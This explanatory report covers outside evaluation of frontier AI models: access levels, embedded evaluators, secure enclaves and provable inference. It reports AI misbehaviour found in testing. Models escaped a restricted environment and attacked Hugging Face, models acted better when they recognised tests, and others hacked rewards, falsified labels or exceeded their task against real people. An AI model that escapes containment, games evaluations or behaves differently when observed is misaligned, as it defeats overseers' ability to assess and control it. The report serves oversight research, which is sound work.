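With more time, an evaluator can find out whether a low score came from the model or from a flaw in the test. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build software around the model or re-run tests that failed. They can find obvious problems but may miss ones that a determined attacker, with more time, would find.

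Evaluators who talk with staff learn things nobody wrote down, including which results the staff don't trust. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) cites an interview in which an Anthropic employee told METR that the company defends against "reward hacks", where a model exploits flaws in the grading of its work, mainly by strengthening the training environments. An evaluator who heard this would know to examine those environments next. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that asks for candid one-on-one talks with relevant staff. One-on-one talks seem important because an engineer may be less frank with a manager in the room.

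### A framework for describing access

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, but doesn't specify what that means. The January 2026 paper by Charnock and colleagues proposes three levels (AL1 to AL3) to define appropriate access, based on access to the model, information about it and time to evaluate it. These levels grade what a developer gives an evaluator, unlike the AALs, which grade the resulting audit.

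| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Black-box use of the model, its checkpoints and helpful-only versions; its written reasoning; the option to switch filters off | Fine-tuning on any data, word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, the filters' responses | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards a custom goal, full access to the filters |
| Training data | Sensitive topics included or left out, the model's intended behavior, areas covered by fine-tuning and safety training | Nothing | A detailed breakdown, and how the developer selected the data |
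| Deployment | The developer's standing instructions to the model, and its tools and permissions | Non-public tool configurations and settings | The design of the software that turns the model into an agent |
| Internal tests | Statements about the results, including conflicting ones | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | A list, their design and their measured performance | Nothing | Filter thresholds, safety training data, rules on staff access |
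| Time | At least 20 working days | Nothing | More than 20 working days |
| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |
| Standard in the EU Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |

The last row is the paper's reading of the Code, which regulators could interpret differently. The Code lets a company meet the "appropriate" requirement in any of those three ways, and Charnock and colleagues match one level to each. They treat AL1 as the minimum a company must provide, and warn that following best practice, or even the state of the art, may not be enough to comply.

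By this reading, some well-known evaluations fell short of AL1, the lowest level. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, while the Code considers 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations. It's a little odd to call AL1 "best practice" if leading companies weren't following it, but this is probably because the paper takes much of AL1 from the Code. That also explains why AL1 includes quite detailed information about safeguards despite its label of "minimal information", since the Code expects evaluators to assess whether safeguards work.

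The paper describes AL2 as "clearly within reach" because it is unlikely to create significant security risks, and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably handle any remaining risks. AL3 was more speculative. As of January, no outside evaluator was known to have tried white-box methods on a closed frontier model.

More of one kind of access can partly make up for a shortage of another. Access to word probabilities, for example, reduces the number of repeated trials an evaluator needs, which helps when time is short. But a backdoor may be easy to find with white-box access and very hard to find without it, even for an evaluator who has the whole training dataset. And an evaluator with three days won't get much out of a thousand pages of documents.

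The framework seems good for testing a model for dangerous abilities, which is its purpose. It leaves out staff interviews and inspection of the company's live systems, which matter when checking claims about how the company manages its models.

### Why testing the finished model isn't enough

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) sets out three objections to this practice. Apollo, which tests models for deception, has an interest in the argument because it wants to do the deeper work itself, but its objections are good.

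The danger may come before release, because companies use their most capable models internally first. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal testing escaped from a restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Apollo points out that testing the final checkpoint couldn't have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

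Many risks also depend on the company's controls and procedures as much as on the model. A developer could in principle build a copy of its internal environment for remote evaluators, but Charnock and colleagues note in their September paper that evaluators would struggle to verify the copy's accuracy, and the real environment changes all the time. These problems are a large part of the case for embedded evaluators. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one example, in which Apollo is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months.

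The third objection is that models may recognise the tests.

The finished model may also hide something that earlier versions showed. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) focuses on the risk of "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. A scheming model would escape detection only if it both behaved well whenever its developer was monitoring it effectively and reasoned in ways evaluators couldn't understand. An earlier checkpoint might be worse at one of these. Models can change a lot during training. In one stage of training for OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which its reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%.

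Apollo also wants evaluators to see a record of what the developer did when it noticed a problem. Suppose staff find alarming passages in a model's reasoning and respond by training it on examples of benign reasoning. That may be a sensible fix, but after several rounds the reasoning will look clean whether or not the cause is gone, and an evaluator can't tell from the final checkpoint how many rounds there were.

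It is uncertain how much testing earlier checkpoints would help. As of July, Apollo had not seen scheming of this kind emerge in the wild, so nobody could say whether earlier checkpoints would show signs of it. But the tests seem easy enough to be worth trying. They can run alongside training, so they needn't delay a release, and a developer could start by running an evaluator's tests itself and sending back the results.

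A model's risks can also change after release. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, suggests testing at intervals throughout a model's life, including after a major update, when the model gains a new tool such as web search, and when outside advances let people get more out of the same model.

Evaluators can test the right version of a model and still miss a serious problem if their tests are unsuited to finding it. Anthropic's automated tests found no severe misalignment in a checkpoint nicknamed "Hacker-Opus", although the checkpoint showed a strong tendency to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

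### Models that recognise tests

During a 2025 test of whether it would flatter a user's political views, Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied "I think you're testing me" (Fortune, 2025). The testers admitted that the test was somewhat clumsy. Researchers call a model's ability to recognize tests evaluation awareness, and it undermines an audit if the model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested.

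At least one model, OpenAI's o3, misbehaved less when its written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI in which researchers edited that reasoning. Removing passages about possibly being in a test raised the rate of covert misbehavior from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. The rate measured before the passages were removed may therefore have understated the problem by nearly half. The experiment required more than black-box access, because an ordinary user can't edit a model's reasoning.

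Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough to catch test awareness, since the model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found spoken awareness in 0.8% of cases and, using the model's activations, unspoken awareness in 6.5%. A newer method that translates activations into words found signs of unspoken awareness 16% of the time. Anthropic has also suppressed the internal signals linked to this awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and some kinds of misbehaviour then increased. Outside evaluators would need similar tools to check how much their own results depend on the model recognising the test.

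These three percentages come from different methods, so they don't form a trend. But an evaluator can no longer assume that a frontier model will mistake a test for real use. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports, based on pre-release tests, that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

#### The Transluce study

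Models may also respond differently depending on who is asking. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues studied this in *User awareness in frontier models*, which the nonprofit lab Transluce published in August 2026. They presented Claude with 280 different user identities through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which shows the model the user's email address. They also supplied a short memory file with the user's name and professional background.

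The user identities came from four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans as the baseline. Claude did four tasks in which the user's identity shouldn't have mattered. It predicted what it would do in ethical dilemmas, estimated its chance of solving hard problems, graded an assistant's answers, and responded to borderline harmful requests. Each setup had 100 items.

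The average effects were small but highly significant. Claude was less confident with well-known AI people than with ordinary users, by 1.4 percentage points that it would act as it had predicted and by 1.5 points that it would solve the hard problems. Its grades were 0.11 points lower out of 10. It also reasoned before answering more often, by 4 points on the dilemmas and 10 points on the borderline requests. The invented people with AI employers produced smaller shifts in the same direction.

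Some individuals had much larger effects. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence on the dilemmas fell by 5 points, nearly eight standard deviations outside the range for ordinary users. Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious when they came from Askell, and 14 points more likely when they came from the linguist Emily Bender. Safety researchers made up only 23 of the 280 identities but eight of the ten with the largest overall effects.

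Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Twenty-two gave lower confidence when the user was Askell, and the drop was statistically significant for 16. None showed a significant increase. The older models often mentioned the user in their reasoning (64% of cases for GLM-4.6 and 30% for Claude Opus 4.5), while the latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3% of cases. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception at 63%.

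The study has some limits. The researchers chose the Claude models for the main experiment partly because those models had shown some of the largest effects in a pilot, and they could see only summaries of the models' reasoning. In a full repeat on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, Askell came 45th, so her effect doesn't fully carry over to that model. The researchers don't consider the shifts obviously harmful so far.

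A model may treat auditors slightly differently from customers if the auditors log in with a work address. They can reduce this risk by running the same tests under several ordinary identities, but that won't help if the questions themselves look like a test.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample the model's behavior when it hasn't detected that it's being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that random samples of real use don't let anyone anticipate new problems. Both seem right, because records of real use show how the model ordinarily behaves but can't include dangerous situations that haven't happened yet. Evaluators therefore still need artificial tests and some way to tell whether the model detected that they were artificial.

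### What deeper access costs

Developers worry most about leaks. Even a model's word probabilities can let an outsider work out details of its size and design, and white-box access could in extreme cases help someone reconstruct the weights. Apollo Research separates information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from ideas that a person can repeat in a few sentences, such as a new training method. A developer can stop evaluators from copying large amounts of data, but it has to rely mainly on confidentiality agreements to protect ideas they can remember.

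Evaluators who work with several companies might pass such ideas on without meaning to. But a developer's own employees know more and can often go straight to a competitor. If outside evaluators faced a strict enough waiting period before joining a competitor, they might in some respects pose less risk than employees. Secure rooms and controlled interfaces can reduce the risk further.

A confidentiality agreement won't always keep findings out of court. A US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. If deep assessments stay voluntary, the companies that agree to them take on legal risks that the others avoid.

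Evaluators can also cause harm. During a test of hacking ability by Britain's AI Security Institute, AI agents with internet access went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened its controls before resuming most testing around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). An evaluator that asks for a powerful model without safeguards should be able to show that it can contain the model.

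Giving outside evaluators access also takes staff time. The company has to vet the evaluators, set up their equipment, supervise them and answer their questions, and tests on live systems can set off false alarms. The evaluators may have even less time to spare. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that leading outside testers, including METR and Apollo, lack both the time and the model access for rigorous tests. If they place staff inside one company, they have fewer people left to test other companies' models.

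More material can also make an evaluator less effective. Chiodo told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has "exactly the same effect" as giving them nothing, and that auditors mainly need access to people. He's exaggerating, but METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, had this problem when they investigated the Hugging Face incident. They spent six days at OpenAI and had so much to analyse that they delegated a substantial part of it to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They also couldn't query the model involved. They would probably have learned more from fewer records, a working copy of the model and a few more weeks.

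The right amount of access depends on the claim being tested. Black-box tests with plenty of time and computing power can largely verify that a public product refuses certain requests. They are weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, and almost no evidence that a company controls the AI agents it uses internally.

Several proposals try to avoid specifying all this in advance by giving outsiders the same access as insiders who do similar work. Apollo Research wants this to be the default for evaluations, and the AI Evaluator Forum wants embedded evaluators to have access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees, except for sensitive data about customers and other third parties. This is a good rule because the company has already built the tools and can't easily argue that they're unnecessary. But a company that never learned to read its models' activations wouldn't have to let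 outsiders read them either. There should therefore also be a fixed minimum, and for new frontier models AL2 plus interviews with staff looks about right.

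## How can evaluators inspect a system without exposing its secrets?

Outside evaluators also have secrets to protect, such as unpublished test questions. A developer that obtains the questions can train its next model on them, and a high score is then poor evidence of ability. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that an evaluation must protect both sides, which they call mutual privacy, and that most work on giving evaluators deeper access has protected only the developer.

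Let $P_D$ be the information the developer wants to keep from the evaluator, and $R_E$ the information the evaluator needs from the developer. If $P_D \cap R_E$ isn't empty, the evaluator needs something the developer wants to hide. The problem is mutual if the developer also needs something the evaluator wants to hide, so that $P_E \cap R_D$ isn't empty either. A developer has no obvious need to see test questions, but it does want to know that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits and keeping the model secure. The easiest way to find out is to watch everything the evaluator types, including the test questions.

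### What each side wants to hide

Developers guard their model designs and training methods as well as their weights. According to one estimate that Bucknall and colleagues cite, improvements in these designs and methods have halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a competitor that learned them could save a lot of money. Training data may contain personal information or invite copyright claims. A developer may also prefer to be vague about which version of a model it submitted, because a more cautious version may do better in a safety test but sell less well.

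Evaluators need to protect their questions, some of which contain dangerous information about subjects such as hacking. They may also need to hide how they score the answers. Volkswagen knew the US emissions test in such detail that its software could recognise the test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed and the air pressure. An AI developer wouldn't need to detect a test this way, because it usually knows when an outside test is taking place and controls the model throughout.

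Most outside evaluators send their questions through an interface the developer runs, so the developer can record all of them. Some developers promise not to keep certain customers' data, but it isn't clear that evaluators get this promise or could check it. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set and held back their fully private one.

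Keeping methods secret from the developer can also weaken an evaluation. METR, then part of an organisation called ARC, tested one of Anthropic's early models. Anthropic said afterwards that it could have helped the testers find more concerning behavior if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can give much of this help by providing more access and information, even if evaluators then waste some time rediscovering what the company already knew. A reasonable compromise is for evaluators to discuss their general approach with the developer but keep the actual questions secret.

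### Contracts, site visits and restricted interfaces

The simplest remedy is a contract in which the evaluator promises not to reveal or reuse what it learns, and the developer promises not to record the tests or train on them. For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest that only part of the audit team should have access, on the developer's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Companies already share secrets on similar terms with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they pay to attack their systems.

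Contracts can cover staff interviews and internal messages, which no technical method handles well. But each side can usually detect a breach only after the damage is done, if at all. The evaluator also has less bargaining power, because most tests are voluntary and a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse to take part.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest that an AI system could summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share directly. An auditor could then ask about millions of internal messages without reading them, but would need some way to test the summaries, especially if the developer's own model produced them.

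Structured access gives evaluators a restricted interface instead of the model's files. The evaluator writes a program, for example one that measures some activations on 1,000 inputs and returns an average. The developer runs it and sends back only the agreed result, so the weights never leave the developer's computers. In a 2023 proposal of this kind, the developer had to read and approve all the audit code. This review protects the model well, but it also shows the developer any test questions in the code.

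A neutral intermediary could hold the developer's and the evaluator's secrets, run the test and tell each side what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but the developer would have to give up some control, and the two sides would have to agree on an intermediary they both trust.

### A test with 500 secret questions

A secure enclave can do some of the intermediary's work. It is a sealed-off part of a computer whose contents even the computer's operator isn't supposed to be able to read. Suppose an evaluator has 500 secret questions and a developer has a secret model. They could run the test like this:

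1. The evaluator puts the questions, the answer key and the scoring rule into a file, adds a long random number and publishes the file's hash. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone with the file can compute, but nobody can work backwards from it to the file. Changing a single comma gives a different hash, so the evaluator has committed itself to these questions without revealing them. The random number stops the developer from checking guesses about the contents.
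2. The developer commits to a model in the same way, by publishing a hash of its weights and settings.
3. Both sides read a short test program, agree to it and compute its hash.
4. The operator starts the program in the enclave. Using a key that the manufacturer built into the chip, the chip signs a statement containing the hash of the program it is running. Each side checks this statement from its own computer, a step called remote attestation.
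5. Each side sends its file in encrypted form, so that only the program in the enclave can read it. The program stops if either file fails to match its published hash.
6. The program puts the 500 questions to the model, marks the answers, and releases a signed message containing the score and the three hashes. It then erases everything else.

Suppose the model gets 310 questions right.

| | Can verify afterwards | Must still take on trust |
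|---|---|---|
| The evaluator | The agreed program tested a model matching the developer's hash, and the score was 310 | The chip kept the questions secret, and customers get the same model |
| The developer | The evaluator fixed the questions and scoring before the test | The chip kept the weights secret, and the questions and answer key are sound |
| Everyone else | Both sides published their hashes before the test, and the signed score refers to them | All of the above, and that the evaluator hadn't already shown the developer the questions |

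The score from one run reveals very little, at most about nine bits of information, because there are only 501 possible scores. But a developer that repeated the test with hundreds of slightly different models might learn something about the questions from the changes in the score, so the two sides should agree on a maximum number of runs.

A bigger drawback is that the evaluator sees only a number, so it can't tell whether the model lacked an ability, refused to answer, or answered in a format the program couldn't read. The program could also report the number of refusals and blank answers, or encrypt the full answers so that only the evaluator could read them. For an ordinary model, this should do the developer little harm, because customers see its answers anyway.

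Both sides also have to trust the chip. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that enclaves shift trust to the manufacturer's keys and built-in software, and to the chip's resistance to attackers who infer secrets from clues such as timing or power use. That is usually better than trusting the other side, since the manufacturer has less at stake in the result, but it's less reassuring if a government might be able to pressure the manufacturer.

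A 2024 proof of concept used enclaves for a private evaluation, but Bucknall and colleagues report that it could only run benchmarks and that the evaluator could see the model's architecture, though not its weights. Companies have since worked on similar hardware protection for customers' data. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* mentions a scheme that Anthropic and Pattern Labs published in June 2025 and Google's Private AI Compute, from November 2025. An open-ended investigation is harder to run in an enclave than a benchmark because the evaluator chooses each test after seeing the last result, so the two sides can't agree in advance on what program to run.

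Cryptography can also remove the need to trust a chip. A model can run on encrypted data, or several computers can split the computation so that none has access to the whole. Researchers have applied both methods to language models, but *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that they add significant overhead.

### Proving which model answered

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could use one to prove that a model with a particular published fingerprint produced a particular output, without revealing the model's weights.

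A checker can verify some huge calculations without repeating them. Suppose a developer says that $C$ is the product of two matrices, $A$ and $B$, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Multiplying them the standard way takes a billion multiplications. The checker can instead choose a random column of numbers, $r$, and test whether $A(Br) = Cr$, which takes only about three million. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime number near two billion, a wrong $C$ passes at most about once in two billion tries.

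Language models mostly multiply matrices, and proof systems use random challenges to check those multiplications. The developer first commits to the weights and to the intermediate numbers in the calculation, so it can't change them afterwards. It then has to answer challenges that a false calculation would almost certainly fail. Extra random numbers hide the weights, and the checker never needs them.

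On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype for provable inference built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says such proofs could help check whether companies comply with requirements on the pace of AI development. According to Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026), the provider first spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights, and this commitment covers about 16 million requests. The provider can then prove requests in batches after answering them.

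Anthropic tested FlashProve on a 4-bit version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token (a word or part of one). Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. At its usual batch speed, FlashProve takes about nine seconds for the same number.

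Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presents another system from the same month. The two compare as follows:

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model size tested | 400 billion parameters | About 32 billion parameters |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens a second | About 44 tokens a second |
| Cost compared with running the model | About 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Longest request tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
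| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it on one CPU thread or core | About 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Checks how the model chose among likely words | No | Yes |

The cost figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic used standard serving software as its baseline and Solberg used Sable's own serving software. Sable's proofs are already cheap, at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. But each proof reveals a little about the calculation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

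FlashProve's proofs also cover less than the headlines suggested. According to Solberg, a proof checks only one token by default, the model's most likely next token. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard. One token is enough for a multiple-choice answer. If each of the 500 questions were 1,024 tokens long, proving all the answers would take about 80 minutes on one H100 chip, which is a short time for an audit. Proving a long agent task is not yet feasible, because it can easily be hundreds of times as long as one of these questions.

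More importantly, FlashProve's proofs don't keep the evaluator's questions secret, because the developer runs the model and sees every question. Bucknall and colleagues found the same problem in earlier proposals to use zero-knowledge proofs for audits. An enclave can protect both sides' secrets if the chip is secure, while FlashProve protects only the developer's secrets but doesn't need special hardware.

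The software may also contain mistakes. The team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol is secure. But Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

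### The model that customers get

An evaluator that has tested a model usually can't confirm that customers get the same one. A provider could send some requests to a cheaper model, compress the weights more than it advertises, or change the hidden instructions. A proof about the tested model doesn't rule any of this out.

Developers could start by giving every version of a model an identifier, which Bucknall and colleagues think they could do without revealing anything about the model. This would help an evaluator catch accidental mix-ups. Proofs could also help detect deliberate substitutions if the developer used the same commitment for the test and for its public service. The auditor could send questions from ordinary customer accounts, save the replies, and later ask for proofs of a random selection. If the provider had used a different model for 5% of replies, 59 checks would have a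 95% chance of including at least one of them. If proving a request costs 72 times as much as running it normally, proving one in every thousand would add about 7% to the provider's computing bill.

An honest provider might fail such a check. FlashProve and Sable both replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary AI calculations give slightly different results depending on the hardware and on how the computer groups requests. The most likely next token in FlashProve's version differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. For Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, the figure is 13.7%. These differences may have little effect on quality, and Sable's versions of two newer models score within two percentage points of the originals on two standard benchmarks. But a single different token can change the rest of a reply,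 so the provider must either serve the whole-number version to its customers or persuade the auditor to accept some mismatches, which could let a dishonest provider avoid detection.

Song's FlashProve-Next tries to avoid this problem. The provider runs its normal software, records intermediate results and later proves a random sample of the steps, allowing for ordinary rounding errors. Sampling reduces the work, but on the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation would require 2,073 samples instead of 315 and make the proofs take about 6.6 times as much computation. In one demonstration, a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, so the method is far from practical for frontier models.

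An auditor with access to the weights on the developer's premises can rerun a sample of saved replies and compare the results, allowing for small numerical differences. This takes roughly as much computation as running the model again, which is less than a zero-knowledge proof takes. The auditor doesn't need such a proof because it is already allowed to use the model. It needs the full inputs, including any hidden instructions, and the random numbers the provider used to choose words. Rerunning looks like the better method at present for audits of frontier developers, while proofs are more useful for customers and others who will never have on-site access.

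None of these methods would reveal a model that the company uses only internally and never mentions to the auditor. Even for a public product, FlashProve covers the model's calculation but not the filters around it or the tools an agent can use.

### Whether the test was any good

The signed score of 310 would look just as convincing if 40 answers in the key were wrong, or if the questions measured something other than the danger described in the claim. Secrecy makes such mistakes harder to find because outside experts can't read the questions.

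The evaluator can reduce this problem by having independent specialists review the questions under a confidentiality agreement before it commits to them. It can also publish a separate hash for each question. After the test, someone else could choose 50 of the 500 questions at random for the evaluator to reveal, and anyone could check them against the hashes and judge their quality. The other 450 would remain usable. When the evaluator retires the test, it can publish the rest so that readers can reassess the old scores.

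## How do outside evaluators fit into a company's own safety decisions?

A test result makes a system safer only if it reaches someone who can act on it. In a large company, that might be an engineer, a risk manager or a director, and each needs something different from an outside evaluator.

### The usual layers of risk control

Most large companies divide risk control among three groups, which specialists in corporate governance call "the three lines". The operating teams that create a risk, such as the people who train a model, manage it day to day. A risk function sets limits, checks whether the operating teams keep to them and advises against plans that look too dangerous. Internal auditors are also employees, but they stay out of both groups' work so that they can check it.

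A board committee questions the managers and hears directly from the internal auditors, which makes it harder for managers to hide a bad report. An auditor from a separate firm also gives an opinion that people outside the company can read.

Suppose a model scores just below its developer's danger threshold for biology. The training team treats this as a pass, but the risk team wants more tests because the margin is small. Internal auditors later find that the training team tested an old checkpoint. The board committee asks why nobody noticed, and the external auditor has to decide whether the company's public statement about the model was accurate. Several groups could have caught the training team's mistake, but most of their checks came after the release.

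AI developers have some of these layers. The Anthropic team that reviewed the company's first risk report did something close to an internal audit. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

### Where an outsider can enter

Outside evaluators can contribute as early as the design of the tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how this worked for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights the company published. OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could fine-tune the models to make them dangerous in biology or hacking. Few outsiders had the resources to run such experiments, so OpenAI instead spent several weeks showing outside evaluators its methods and results. It changed the fine-tuning procedure in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected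 the others. Advice is easy to follow at this stage, but whoever gives it is no longer well placed to audit the test.

An outsider can also review the risk report once the company has drafted it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. A reviewer who sees only the report is unlikely to learn about evidence the company left out.

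Outside evaluators often have little time to test a model just before its release. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports that its tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra lasted three days, with the model's reasoning visible for two of them. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, against 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but in 41–51% of samples it mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. In February 2026, Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. An evaluator can refuse to vouch for a model, but the company still decides whether to release it.

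After an incident, a company may need outside evaluators because the public no longer trusts the company's own account. The evaluators' work depends heavily on individual employees at the company. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, describes the investigation of the Hugging Face attack from the inside. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, which was still developing its policies for such an investigation while this one was under way.

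An outside evaluator can also report to the board. Directors can demand an explanation from managers and can see material that the company won't publish. But they depend on those managers for most of what they know, so an outside evaluator's report may be especially useful to them.

Embedded evaluators could in principle observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and talk directly to employees, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes. The main advantage is probably timing, because an evaluator who hears about a worrying checkpoint in the week it appears can ask for another test while the training team can still change course.

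### The pledges of 12 September 2026

According to Krywko, Amodei wrote in his September essay on slowing down AI development that evaluators embedded at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but it could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavorable.

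Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that day by pledging that OpenAI would do the same. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that he promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. By then, details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the field and the public.

Anthropic announced its partnership with the consulting firm Accenture six days later. Accenture already had a commercial tie to Anthropic as the largest user of Claude Code, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. On 15 October, Anthropic added in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access.

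In October, weeks after the pledge, OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who all worked on safety. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak and colleagues denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs allowed. They worried that OpenAI might use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR or sharply reduce outside auditors' access, and they urged the company to keep Altman's promise.

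OpenAI continued that work. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internals of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

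### What the evaluators may examine

Some agreements give a team a broad job, while others cover a single training run or one set of tests.

| Evaluator | People and time | What it examines | What it can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October 2026 | Risks from Anthropic's models | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams |
| Accenture at Anthropic | A team led by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business | Models' alignment, their behavior under attack, and their safeguards | Access comparable to an employee's, under Anthropic's general plan for embedded evaluators |
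| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, records of changes to training, monitoring systems, and some researchers |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | A team of interpretability researchers | Problems that arise during training | Models' internals, analysed with Goodfire's own software |
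| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments planned | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, and safety documents |

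SecureBio, which has a test of models' virology knowledge, also works with Anthropic as an evaluator. Anthropic was in early discussions with Hugging Face.

METR's arrangement at Anthropic is the broadest of those in the table. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic also gave the team company equipment and a workspace. At OpenAI, METR can set its own priorities and choose its own experiments, but only within the run and access the two have agreed on.

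Goodfire's work is the least like an audit. It is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to make their models safer, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That doesn't make it less useful, but a company that hires someone to fix problems in a training run still needs someone else to check the result.

Six people can't cover everything a frontier developer does. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. By that standard, no embedded team could audit the whole company. Giving the team a narrow task is a reasonable solution, as long as readers don't mistake its findings for a judgment of everything else the company does.

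### What the evaluators may publish

The terms on publication differ too.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them within preset categories, and decides what falls into those categories | OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
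| Other limits | Anthropic has no veto over findings | See the rule on conversations below | No published results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the evaluator can say about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended significantly on it | How redactions affected the conclusions, and which questions it couldn't assess | What access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected the conclusions |
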